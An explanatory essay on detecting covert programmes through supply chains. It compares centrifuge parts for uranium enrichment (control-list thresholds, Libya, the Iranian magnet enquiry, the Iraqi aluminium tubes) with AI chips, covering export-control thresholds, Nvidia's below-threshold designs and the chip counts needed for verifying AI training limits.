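# Centrifuge components and AI chips as targets of supply-chain detection

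## What centrifuges and AI chips are, and how purchases reveal a hidden programme

Supply-chain detection means finding a hidden programme from its orders, purchases, shipments and stocks of goods. Intelligence agencies have used it mainly against secret uranium enrichment. A state can put an enrichment plant underground or inside an ordinary-looking factory, but it has usually had to buy much of the equipment abroad, and those purchases leave traces with suppliers, shippers, banks and customs offices. Iraq's purchasing agents left such traces across Europe in the 1980s. Jack Boureston wrote in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that these led analysts to suspect a centrifuge programme, though they learned the programme's full scope only after the 1991 Gulf War.

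Researchers on AI governance have since asked whether something similar could work for artificial intelligence. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed the record of nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, long concentrated on sites that states had declared, and Baker found that this older system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty, because someone would have to find the data centres that inspectors do not know about.

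### Gas centrifuges

Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs depend on, and nearly all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* gives 3 to 5 per cent for most power reactors and at least 90 per cent for weapons. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so enrichment plants separate them by mass, which differs by little more than 1 per cent.

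A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. Operators convert the uranium into uranium hexafluoride gas and feed it into the rotor, a thin-walled tube that turns at very high speed inside a vacuum. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall and the lighter ones stay nearer the middle. A slow circulation along the tube then carries the lighter gas to one end and the heavier gas to the other, and fixed pipes draw off the two streams. The product stream is only slightly richer in uranium-235 than the gas that came in.

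The rotor's speed matters most. In practice, a centrifuge's output rises roughly with the square of the speed at the rotor's rim but only in direct proportion to the rotor's length, as Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Scott Kemp explained in Physics Today (2008). But spinning strains the rotor's wall and can tear it apart. The strain is greater in denser materials, so the top speed depends on the ratio of the material's strength to its density. The few suitable materials are maraging steel (a very strong steel alloy), high-strength aluminium alloys, and composites made with strong fibres. Longer machines join several tubes with bellows, short flexible joints made of similar materials. All of these parts need very close tolerances, because a slight imbalance can destroy the rotor.

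The Zangger Committee, a group of 39 supplier states, keeps a "trigger list" of nuclear equipment whose export calls for international safeguards. According to the current text, in the IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025), many of a centrifuge's non-rotating parts are neither hard to make nor made of unusual materials. A plant needs so many of them, however, that "quantities can provide an important indication of end use". An order for motor parts or casings may therefore become suspicious only when it is very large, such as ten thousand pieces, whereas a single rotor tube may be suspicious for what it is.

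Enrichment plants need many centrifuges because each one enriches the gas only a little and handles only milligrams of it per second. Plants connect the machines in series to reach a higher enrichment and in parallel to get a useful flow, an arrangement called a cascade. The industry measures enrichment work in separative work units (SWU), which combine how much uranium a plant processes with how far it separates the isotopes. Making one kilogram of uranium enriched to 5 per cent takes about 8 SWU. According to the World Nuclear Association, a year's fuel for one large power reactor takes about 140,000 SWU. A modern European centrifuge delivers 40 to 100 SWU a year, so supplying that reactor takes between about 1,400 and 3,500 machines.

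The centrifuges a first-time proliferator can obtain are much weaker. Early centrifuges produced 1 SWU a year or less, and the designs that spread to Pakistan in the 1970s produced perhaps 2 to 5. Boureston cites a report for the Japanese government, according to which North Korea could have made 60 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium by running 2,700 centrifuges for three years. Western officials checked the calculations and concluded that they implied only 1 to 2 SWU a year per machine.

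A hall containing thousands of centrifuges is not hard to hide. Wood, Glaser and Kemp estimate that a typical plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, comparable to a food-service building, while the older gaseous-diffusion plants used 10,000. Most of the piping runs below atmospheric pressure, so very little gas leaks out, and nobody can detect the traces from more than a few kilometres away. They concluded that finding a covert plant from these signs is impractical unless one already knows where to look. This is the main reason purchases have mattered so much in the nuclear case.

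### Libya, 2003

Libya is the clearest example of what tracking shipments can achieve. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Dutch part of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company, in the 1970s. He built a purchasing network to supply Pakistan's programme and later used it to sell the technology to others. In September 2000 Libya received two sample machines of a more advanced type. It then ordered 5,000 and later raised the order to 10,000, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), which names 13 countries where firms or individuals made or shipped goods for the network. Daniel Salisbury estimated in RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023) that an order of that size required around a million parts, many of which were machined at a factory in Malaysia. American intelligence had penetrated the network, and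 by 2000 it had information that centrifuge technology was being shipped to Libya. On 4 October 2003 the freighter *BBC China*, sailing from Dubai to Tripoli, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in Italy, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts. HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* reported that Libya was by then about six months into secret talks with the United States and Britain but had not given a date for a visit to its weapons sites. The Bush administration believed that the seizure sped up the process. On 19 December Libya publicly gave up its programme.

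The decisive information came from people inside the network, not from customs statistics. According to Salisbury, the containers added tangible proof that the two governments could use without exposing all of their sources. The watchers missed a further shipment of components, which reached Libya in March 2004, according to an IAEA report quoted by Business Recorder.

Analysts also overestimated what Libya could do with the parts it bought. *Case Study: Libya* (2005), by a US presidential commission, found that they knew fairly accurately what Libya had bought, but had judged that it could make enough uranium for a warhead as early as 2007, which later inspections showed to be unrealistic. The parts delivered for the big order included no rotating components. The commission called it "a fundamental analytical error" to equate procurement with capability, since a state that can buy parts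 may still be unable to make them work together.

### AI chips

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its outputs, and almost all of that work is multiplication and addition. An AI chip carries out a great many of these operations at once. Developers link thousands of chips into a cluster and run it for weeks or months.

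The basic unit of this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training the most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10^25 FLOP, or ten million billion billion operations. Developers have since gone well past that figure. FLOP measures the total work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip or cluster does it, much as SWU per year measures a centrifuge plant's capacity.

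Since chips differ widely in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022 that performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision common in training. If a cluster sustains 40 per cent of that in practice, a run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 2,900 H100-equivalents for a hundred days, or half as many for two hundred. A hidden enrichment plant can also run fewer machines for longer, so the number of machines alone does not determine what a programme can produce.

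Several companies are involved in making each chip. A company such as Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon designs the circuits and leaves the manufacturing to others. A fabrication plant then prints the circuits on silicon wafers with lithography scanners, the most important chipmaking tools. Many leading-edge chips need scanners that use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of these, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure*. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90 per cent of the world's advanced fabrication.

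The printed wafers yield the logic, the part that computes. The logic needs data quickly and gets it from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside it. Three firms make HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC then mounts the logic and memory together on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. The logic is made about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. Server makers then build the chips into servers, often eight to each, along with ordinary processors and networking equipment. The buyer installs the servers in a data centre, which provides power and cooling.

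Epoch AI estimates that the four designers just named took over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic. The wafers used for advanced logic are also in demand for phones, personal computers and networking chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). An observer would therefore learn more about AI from an order for packaging than from an order for wafers.

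AI chips differ from centrifuges in two ways that seem important at this stage. First, the Libyan error of mistaking purchases for capability should be smaller with chips. A crate of centrifuge casings is very far from a working cascade, whereas an AI server arrives as a working machine. Its owner still needs power, cooling, networking and competent engineers to use it, which is not trivial but is much less than a cascade requires. Second, AI clusters run hot, so Wasil and colleagues regard infrared imaging as particularly promising, though they warn that coarse measurements of energy use may reveal only large violations. Other methods would probably help more with tracking chips than they ever did with tracking centrifuge parts.

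### What an AI agreement might forbid

No international agreement yet limits AI training, so the rules that purchases might help to verify are still proposals. The simplest is a cap that bans training runs above a certain number of FLOP or requires a licence for them. Other proposals limit the data centres themselves, by computing capacity, networking or location. An unregistered cluster would violate such a rule whatever its owner was computing on it. Wasil and colleagues also consider a joint international project with a monopoly on certain kinds of advanced development. Baker gives an example of a rule based on what a model can do, which would require training to stop once the model's skill at cyberattacks reached a set level.

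Tracking chips helps with some of these rules but hardly at all with others. It can provide evidence of whether a state has enough hardware outside its declared sites for a forbidden run. Wasil and colleagues expect that checking what happens inside a declared data centre will require inspections, and probably chips that log their own activity.

A limit in FLOP also has to be translated into hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a technical study of such agreements, notes that the parties can set the threshold as total work or as processing speed, but either way they must specify which types of chip to track. The study covers AI accelerators and leaves open whether consumer graphics chips or ordinary processors could also produce a violation. Physics determines the SWU needed for a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium once the feed and waste levels are given, but the FLOP needed for a dangerous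 model fall as algorithms improve, so Baker suggests updating any threshold to keep pace.

Supply-chain detection focuses on chips mostly because the other ingredients of AI are harder to track. Anyone can copy data and software at almost no cost, and researchers carry their knowledge in their heads. Chips are physical objects that someone has to make, ship and install, so others can in principle count them, and only a few firms can make them. Baker confines the analysis to AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips because verification looks relatively tractable there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) goes further and calls for treating AI chips "with a seriousness similar to nuclear materials", with central monitoring of the supply chain to make secret projects less likely.

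### The working parts of supply-chain detection

Supply-chain detection involves seven tasks for both centrifuges and chips. Mistakes in the early tasks carry through to the end. For example, if the definition of the item leaves out a usable chip, suppliers will not report its sale and nobody will count it.

1. Define the items. Governments do this with control lists, official lists of goods whose export needs a licence, which rest on technical thresholds. The trouble lies with dual-use items, which have both permitted and forbidden uses. Aerospace firms buy maraging steel too.

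2. Estimate the quantity that matters. This means working back from a bomb's worth of uranium, or from a FLOP limit, to a number of machines, and then asking whether a purchase of that size would stand out from ordinary trade.

3. Get suppliers to report. A manufacturer hears from a buyer before the goods exist, which makes its sales office potentially the earliest source of warning. Banks see the payments, and Wasil and colleagues suggest requiring them to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware.

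4. Screen buyers. The customer on the order form may be a front company, a firm that buys goods while hiding the real user. For American arms exports, the State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks on transactions before it grants a licence, again before shipment, and again after delivery. Wasil and colleagues see it as a model for chips.

5. Trace the goods. An honest first sale does not rule out diversion, in which a lawfully sold item moves on to a forbidden user, place or use. The parts for Libya went from Malaysia to Dubai before they were loaded for Tripoli. Customs records may help, for example if a region imports far more AI chips than its declared data centres can use. For chips there is also location verification, usually by timing a chip's replies to servers at known places.

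6. Count stocks. If inspectors know how many items the factories made, and can find or account for each one, whatever is missing becomes the thing to explain. For AI this would mean a chip register, with the owner and site of every covered chip. It also takes continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of monitoring, because inspectors cannot easily trust a count that has gaps in it.

7. Allow for home production. A state that makes its own machines does not import them, and the watcher has to look for tools and materials instead. Libya bought a precision machine workshop through the Khan network to support its centrifuge programme. With chips, the equivalent purchases are chipmaking tools and components such as HBM, and here stockpiles complicate the picture. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new American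 export controls closed off the trade.

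## How clearly an item points to a forbidden use

A control list has to cover the goods that a hidden programme needs without disrupting ordinary trade. This is easy when an item has only one use. A finished centrifuge rotor has almost no use except separating isotopes, so an order for one is suspicious. The steel in the rotor is also used in aircraft and tooling, so an order for steel is much less suspicious. AI chips are more like the steel than the rotor, and that is probably the most important difference between tracking centrifuges and tracking chips.

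### The two nuclear lists

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which 48 governments coordinate their rules on nuclear exports, keeps two lists. Its trigger list dates from 1978 and covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. That phrase comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Zangger Committee's trigger list is also based on it. The group added a list of dual-use items in 1992. According to its own history, which appears in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), it did so because a member of the treaty had bought dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover and used them to build trigger-list equipment for itself. The group does not name the country, but it is evidently Iraq.

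An official applies the trigger list by asking what the maker designed the item to do. The list's entries are explicitly examples, so the official can still stop a rotor with a shape nobody foresaw. The dual-use list is definitive and narrowly worded because an official can't determine what a bar of steel was designed to do and can only measure it.

The two lists also carry different export conditions. A state without nuclear weapons can import trigger-list equipment only if it accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities. For dual-use goods, the buyer must tell the exporting government what the goods are for and where they will be, and promise not to use them for explosives or in unsafeguarded nuclear work. Under the guidelines in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), governments should also check that the goods suit the stated use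 and that the use suits the buyer. A catch-all rule, which the group adopted in 2004, requires a licence even for unlisted goods if they may be intended for nuclear explosives. Purpose therefore matters for every item, but for dual-use goods the evidence of purpose has to come from outside the item.

### The thresholds

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023) define a rotor tube as a thin-walled cylinder, especially designed or prepared, between 75 and 650 millimetres across and with walls no thicker than 12 millimetres. It must also consist of a material with a high ratio of strength to density. There are three kinds:

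- maraging steel capable of an ultimate tensile strength of at least 1.95 gigapascals (GPa), which is the pull per unit of area that breaks it;
- aluminium alloy capable of at least 0.46 GPa;
- fibre for composites with a specific tensile strength of at least 76,200 metres and a specific modulus, a measure of stiffness, of at least 3.18 million metres.

The aluminium figure is low beside the steel one, but aluminium is only about a third as dense. The fibre threshold is a length, about 76 kilometres, because it is strength divided by weight per unit of volume. A fibre at the threshold could hang that far from a hook before its own weight snapped it.

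These figures change occasionally. A 2008 European Union text set the steel threshold at 2.05 GPa, so the current one covers somewhat weaker steel. The aluminium threshold is the same now as in that text. The American export rules, in the NRC's *Appendix B to Part 110*, still listed 1.95 GPa for steel and 0.46 GPa for aluminium in August 2026.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 2 Guidelines* (2023), which contain the dual-use list, apply the same two metal thresholds to the raw alloys but add conditions on shape and size. High-strength aluminium needs a licence only as tubes or solid cylinders more than 75 millimetres across. Maraging steel needs one in any form, unless every dimension is 75 millimetres or less. For carbon fibre, the threshold is 235 kilometres of hanging length, about three times the trigger list's figure for rotor materials, or an equally demanding stiffness. The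 higher threshold seems sensible, since far more people buy carbon fibre than rotors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group updated the dual-use list again in July 2025.

### From rotor to machine tool

The goods form a rough ladder, in which each step down makes an innocent explanation easier to believe.

| Item | List | Innocent uses | What an order suggests by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete rotor | Trigger | Practically none | An enrichment programme |
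| Rotor tube | Trigger | None for a true rotor tube, but rocket casings can look like one | Enrichment, if the design is known |
| Bellows | Trigger | Other flexible metal joints are common in industry | Enrichment, if size and material both fit |
| Maraging steel, strong aluminium, carbon fibre | Dual-use | Aerospace, tooling, rockets | Little, without the amount and the buyer |
| Precision machine tool | Dual-use | Most advanced manufacturing | Very little |

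Items earlier in the supply chain have more honest buyers and require more work before the buyer has a centrifuge. A lathe needs a licence if it can position its cutting tool to better than 6 micrometres, but many engineering firms want that accuracy for work unrelated to uranium.

Items closer to a finished centrifuge usually point more clearly to enrichment, but some tools are exceptions. The dual-use list also contains the mandrels and dies used to shape rotors and bellows, and equipment for straightening rotors. Hardly anyone outside enrichment would want these, so an order for such a mandrel would be much stronger evidence of enrichment than an order for several tonnes of steel.

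A material with many uses can also point to a forbidden one if it is scarce. Iran's IR-2m centrifuge has bellows made of maraging steel, and many countries cannot make the high-grade steel they need. Burkhard and Albright, in *Further Indications of Iran's Renewed Interest in Maraging Steel*, noted that Iran had not made any IR-2m centrifuges in years, which led to speculation that a lack of the steel was holding up production. If a programme is known to be short of a material, a new attempt to buy it deserves attention, even if many aerospace firms also buy it.

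The items that point most clearly to a forbidden use are often the hardest to observe, because a state that makes its own rotors never orders one. Observers then have to rely on the least specific items, as they did with Iraq, and they mainly look for telling combinations. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Indicators of Clandestine Production of Highly Enriched Uranium Using Gas Centrifuges* lists special alloys, magnets, bearing technology, precision machine tools, vacuum valves and fluorine chemicals. Each has ordinary buyers, but few of them want the whole set. For this reason, *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade* (Albright, Stricker and Wood, 2013) recommended government watch lists of key goods, which can bring together orders that would look harmless to each supplier separately.

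### The ring magnets, 2011

In late 2011 an Iranian company used a Chinese commercial website to enquire about 100,000 ring-shaped magnets, according to AFP's *Iran sought nuclear parts in China* (2013). Ring magnets help hold the top of the spinning rotor in place in some centrifuges. David Albright, a former IAEA inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, published the enquiry in February 2013. He argued in a report quoted by the Jerusalem Post that it implied "an Iranian intention to greatly expand" its number of IR-1 centrifuges, the country's first-generation machine. At two magnets per machine, the order would have been enough for 50,000 centrifuges. That was more than five times the number Iran had, according to Physics Today's *Iran attempted large-scale purchase of banned centrifuge magnets* (2013).

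The magnets matched Iran's IR-1 centrifuge less closely than some headlines implied. Arms Control Wonk (2013) reported that Albright had worked with an unnamed European government and a centrifuge expert, and that they concluded the specifications generally matched but the bearing would need minor modifications. Yousaf Butt, a nonproliferation researcher, objected in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Latest Smoking Gun on Iran's Nuclear Program Just Another Misfire* that such magnets are also used in loudspeakers, electric motors and medical scanners. He also asked why anyone buying 100,000 magnets for a critical part would order them almost the right size.

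This objection is good but not decisive. The magnets' material, a cheap ceramic called barium strontium ferrite, also supports it. For magnets in centrifuge bearings, the trigger list includes an energy product (roughly, the magnetic energy a material can store) above 80 kilojoules per cubic metre, and ferrites usually reach about half of that at best. But this is only one of several possible properties on the list, so a lower energy product does not rule the magnets out.

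The size of the order, which made the news, is also ambiguous. Although a hundred thousand magnets is an enormous number for centrifuges, it would be unremarkable for a loudspeaker factory. The most incriminating fact was probably that Canada had sanctioned the buyer in 2012 for supporting Iran's "proliferation sensitive" activities.

Outsiders could not settle the argument because Albright withheld the magnets' dimensions to avoid helping other would-be proliferators. Warrick (2013) reported in *Iran's Bid to Buy Banned Magnets Stokes Fears about Major Expansion* that it was also unclear whether the purchase had succeeded. Chips would at least avoid the problem of secret dimensions, since manufacturers publish the specifications.

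### The Iraqi aluminium tubes, 2001

A decade earlier, a similar argument about dimensions had helped make the case for the Iraq war. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, 81 millimetres across and with walls about 3 millimetres thick. The CIA judged they were for centrifuge rotors. Specialists at the US Department of Energy, which had most of the government's centrifuge expertise, thought they were more likely to be casings for artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. The White House accepted the CIA's view. The Washington Post (2003) reported that Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had described the tubes as "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs".

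The tubes met every numerical requirement in the trigger list's definition of a rotor tube. Their diameters were within the range, their walls were thin enough and the alloy was strong enough. But they did not meet the definition's non-numerical requirement of being "especially designed or prepared".

IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002. In a preliminary assessment on 8 January 2003, the agency found that the tubes were "not directly suitable" for enrichment but were "consistent" with ordinary artillery rockets. Iraq said its engineers had been copying a foreign rocket. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, replied that Iraq had sought tubes made 50 per cent more precisely than rocket casings require, according to PBS (2003). The strongest American argument was that Iraq had no reason to pay for precision a rocket did not need.

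The IAEA assembled a team of centrifuge manufacturing experts, who reviewed Iraqi design documents, purchase records and committee minutes, and interviewed Iraqi staff. This allowed them to reconstruct why the rocket engineers had kept changing the tubes' tolerances. In March 2003 the agency concluded that the tubes were not likely to have been for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in one. Inspectors also found documents about an attempt to buy carbon fibre, which Iraq had used for rotors in its earlier secret programme. The IAEA had reported in February that the fibre's specifications themselves did not fit a rotor. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) later wrote that evidence from the inspections and from after the fall of Baghdad contradicted the administration's account of the tubes.

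The American error was, roughly, to ask whether the tubes could become rotors. With enough work they perhaps could, but it would have been better to ask which explanation, rotors or rockets, made these particular tubes more likely. The rocket explanation fit well, since Iraq already had rockets of exactly that diameter. The secrecy of the purchase did not help to decide between the two, because United Nations sanctions barred Iraq from buying such tubes for either purpose.

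### Performance thresholds for AI chips

No AI chip is "especially designed or prepared" for a forbidden training run. Designers build the chips for training and running models in general, and whether a run is forbidden depends on its size or on who has declared it. Governments therefore define AI chips by performance, much as they define steel by strength. Britain, for example, has a control aimed at chips "most suitable for AI training" and planned to amend the control's technical parameters in 2025, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/06* (2025).

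The American thresholds have had the most influence on the market. The Commerce Department calculates a chip's "total processing performance" by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Under the October 2023 rules, a data-centre chip needs a licence for China if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and its performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. The density test is meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small, fast ones. A lower tier covers chips that score at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

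Nvidia has designed chips to fall under these thresholds. The first version of the rule, in October 2022, applied only to chips that scored at least 4,800 and had links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which computed about as fast as the chips they were based on but had links of 400 gigabytes per second. After the Commerce Department dropped the test for links, Nvidia offered the H20. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Its density is about 2.9, just under the threshold of 3.2.

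The H20 had more memory than the H100 and could read from it faster, at about 4 terabytes per second against 3.35. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip runs a finished model, so the H20 did well at that job, though it was slow at training. The threshold measured arithmetic but not memory. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence because of its memory and link speeds, but it reversed that decision within months. A January 2026 rule went further and opened case-by-case review to chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. That range includes the H200, which computes as fast as an H100.

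Steelmakers could in principle do the same by selling an alloy slightly below 1.95 GPa. But if someone turned that alloy into a rotor, an official could still call the rotor especially designed and stop it. Chips are controlled only by a numerical threshold, so when a useful chip falls below it, the government has to write a new rule or intervene by letter, as it did with the H20.

A threshold for each chip does not limit the total computing power that someone can assemble from weaker chips. A hundred-day run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 2,900 H100s or, at the same efficiency, about 19,000 H20s or about 23,000 of Nvidia's V100s. The V100, a chip from 2017, scores only 2,000 and falls below every threshold in the 2023 rule. These chip counts are optimistic because older chips have less memory and slower links, so a real cluster would spend more time waiting. The V100s would also draw more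 than three times as much electricity as the H100s. Using old chips in bulk is therefore expensive and conspicuous, but possible.

A gaming chip's design also doesn't reliably show what the chip will be used for. The 2023 rule exempts chips that score below 4,800 if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. This is about the closest the chip rules come to an "especially designed" test. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, exceeded the limit with a score of about 5,300, so Nvidia then sold a less powerful version in China, the RTX 4090 D, which scored about 4,700. A single card in a bedroom is almost certainly for games, but ten thousand of the same card in a warehouse are almost certainly for something else.

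### Why the chip itself reveals so little

An AI chip can do permitted and forbidden work on the same day. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that a single training cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Switching between these uses requires different software but no change to the hardware.

Centrifuges are also dual-use, since a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, which is why the IAEA inspects declared plants. This ambiguity hardly matters for a hidden plant. A state with a safeguards agreement has to declare its enrichment, so a secret enrichment plant is a violation whatever it produces. A rotor can help reveal such a violation because it is good evidence of enrichment, whereas a chip is good evidence only of computing, which nobody proposes to ban.

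Evidence that AI chips are being put to a forbidden use has to come from how many there are, where they are and what they are computing. Eight chips at a university are not evidence of a forbidden use, but twenty thousand at an undeclared site would be as serious as an undeclared enrichment plant if the agreement required large clusters to be registered. If the agreement limited only training runs, an observer would still have to find out what the cluster had computed.

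### Distinguishability and integration

Daley draws on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare technologies on two variables. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether its military and civilian versions develop along the same path, how and where their owners deploy them, and how quickly a civilian version can become a military one. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civil economy use the technology.

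When a technology's permitted and forbidden uses are hard to tell apart, states need closer inspection, and if the technology is also widespread, that inspection exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to do worst when both problems occur together, and they find that it nearly always has. The uses of nuclear technology as a whole are hard to tell apart, but they are few and mostly isolated from everything else, so states could accept inspections.

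They compare whole weapons technologies, not components, so applying the scheme to steel and chips goes somewhat beyond its original scope. If "military" is read as "forbidden", the four items would probably fit the scheme as follows.

Rotors are highly distinguishable, because few firms outside enrichment have any reason to own one. They are also barely integrated into the rest of the economy, so inspecting a rotor workshop reveals little about it.

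Civilian and forbidden uses of maraging steel are hard to tell apart, because the same bar can become a centrifuge rotor or an aircraft part. The steel is moderately integrated into the economy. It is important in aerospace and tooling, but most of the economy does not depend on it.

AI chips are also hard to distinguish by use, and their integration is high and rising. Companies use them for search, advertising, drug design and software, and armed forces use them too. An inspector who learned exactly what a large cluster was doing might also learn trade secrets and military plans. This puts AI chips in the worst category of the scheme, and Vaynman and Volpe are accordingly pessimistic about limits on military AI. Daley is a little more hopeful about computing hardware, because a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a physical installation that needs power, cooling and a concentrated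 supply chain. I think the two views are compatible, because a large cluster is fairly easy to detect even though its purpose is hard to determine.

Lithography scanners are the most difficult to classify. An extreme-ultraviolet scanner is unmistakable, but it prints phone processors as readily as AI chips, so its distinguishability is low when the aim is to tell forbidden from permitted use. Scanners and the chips they print also differ in integration. Advanced chips are everywhere, whereas the scanners are very expensive and found in only a few plants. Inspectors would have few places to visit, but at each one they would be close to some of the world's most valuable manufacturing secrets.

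## How many items a hidden programme needs, compared with ordinary trade

Since a chip looks the same whatever it is computing, much of the evidence has to come from the size of a purchase. How good that evidence is depends on two numbers. The first, the quantity that matters, is the smallest diversion worth detecting, such as the centrifuges for one bomb a year or the chips for one forbidden training run. The second, the signal share, is that quantity divided by the ordinary trade or stock around it. If a hidden programme needs 1,000 items and honest buyers take 2,000 a year, the share is 50 per cent and somebody in the trade will probably notice. If honest buyers take ten million a year, the share is 0.01 per cent and the purchase is too small to stand out.

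The number of items a hidden programme needs depends on how long the violator is willing to wait. Ordinary trade could mean the world's stock, a year's sales, one country's imports or one company's orders, and this choice can change the result a thousandfold.

### One bomb a year

Albright and colleagues assumed that one weapon needs roughly 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium and that each kilogram takes 200 SWU of enrichment work, so making one bomb a year takes about 5,000 SWU a year. Dividing that figure by the annual output of one centrifuge gives the number of centrifuges needed. Each centrifuge needs a bottom bearing, and in the Pakistani and Iranian designs each also has three fast-acting valves, which shut off the gas to protect the centrifuge from crashing.

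| Output per machine (SWU a year) | A machine of about that output | Machines and bearings | Fast-acting valves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Early Soviet design | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | Iran's IR-1 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 | Iraq's design of the 1980s | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| 5 | The type Libya ordered | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | Pakistan's third design | 500 | 1,500 |

The calculation assumes natural uranium as the starting material and a year of steady running without breakdowns. A state that could wait three years would need a third as many machines. One that started from low-enriched reactor fuel would also need fewer, because most of the separative work goes into the first few per cent of enrichment. Breakdowns would raise the number. All six production-scale cascades at Pakistan's first plant failed within six months.

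A weak centrifuge may be somewhat easier to build, but a programme that uses it needs more raw material, bearings, valves and vacuum pumps. A stronger machine of the same size reduces those quantities but requires materials that are harder to get or to work with. The proliferating states in the survey by Albright and colleagues mostly chose machines of between 1 and 5 SWU for their first plants. Neither choice avoids the export controls, because the programme must order either very large quantities or scarce materials.

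Real programmes have also ordered well above the minimum. In 2001 Iran ordered 10,000 IR-1 machines of 1 SWU each, enough for two bombs a year. Libya's order for 10,000 machines of about 5 SWU each would have been enough for ten bombs a year. A system that could detect only purchases on that scale would have detected both orders but would miss a smaller programme.

### The trade around a centrifuge order

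There is almost no open trade in rotors. The few legitimate transfers are between governments or approved by them, as when China gave up its own centrifuge programme in the 1990s and bought Russian machines. An order for 1,000 rotors from an unknown company could easily exceed all the other open-market orders that year, so the signal share is close to or above 100 per cent.

Rotors stand out because the companies that do nearly all of the world's enrichment don't buy them on the open market. A bomb needs little enrichment compared with civilian reactors. The world has about 400 power reactors, and at 140,000 SWU a year for a large one, they need somewhere around 50 million SWU a year. The 5,000 SWU for a bomb is 0.01 per cent of that.

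A declared enrichment plant makes a hidden programme's orders much harder to notice. Iran designed its plant at Natanz to hold 50,000 IR-1 machines, which Albright and colleagues describe as enough in theory to fuel the Bushehr power reactor. That estimate seems generous, since 50,000 SWU is only about a third of what a large reactor uses, but if a reactor needs more machines, the contrast with a bomb programme is greater. To detect 5,000 hidden machines, suppliers who believed they were equipping Natanz would have had to notice orders for 55,000 sets of parts instead of 50,000. Spares and breakages could explain that 10 per cent difference. A state with no civil enrichment has no such explanation for even its first few hundred sets.

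The signal share for dual-use goods must be much lower, but it is hard to say by how much because there seems to be no reliable public figure for the tonnage of maraging steel that aerospace and tooling firms buy each year. The share is probably lower still for magnets. At two per machine, a minimal plant of 5,000 IR-1s would need 10,000 ring magnets, a tenth of the number in the Iranian enquiry that caused an argument in 2013. Vacuum pumps, valves and measuring equipment probably fall between magnets and rotors. They have many legitimate buyers, but few countries can make them to the standard a centrifuge plant needs, so a handful of suppliers receive most of the relevant orders.

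### One training run

A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 H100s, ten times as many as the 10^25 run described earlier. This again assumes that each chip sustains about 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed, or 4×10^14 useful operations per second.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China, or roughly 3 per cent of the global total at the end of 2025. That implies a world stock of about 22 million. The run's chips would then make up 0.13 per cent of the world stock, or roughly one chip in 760.

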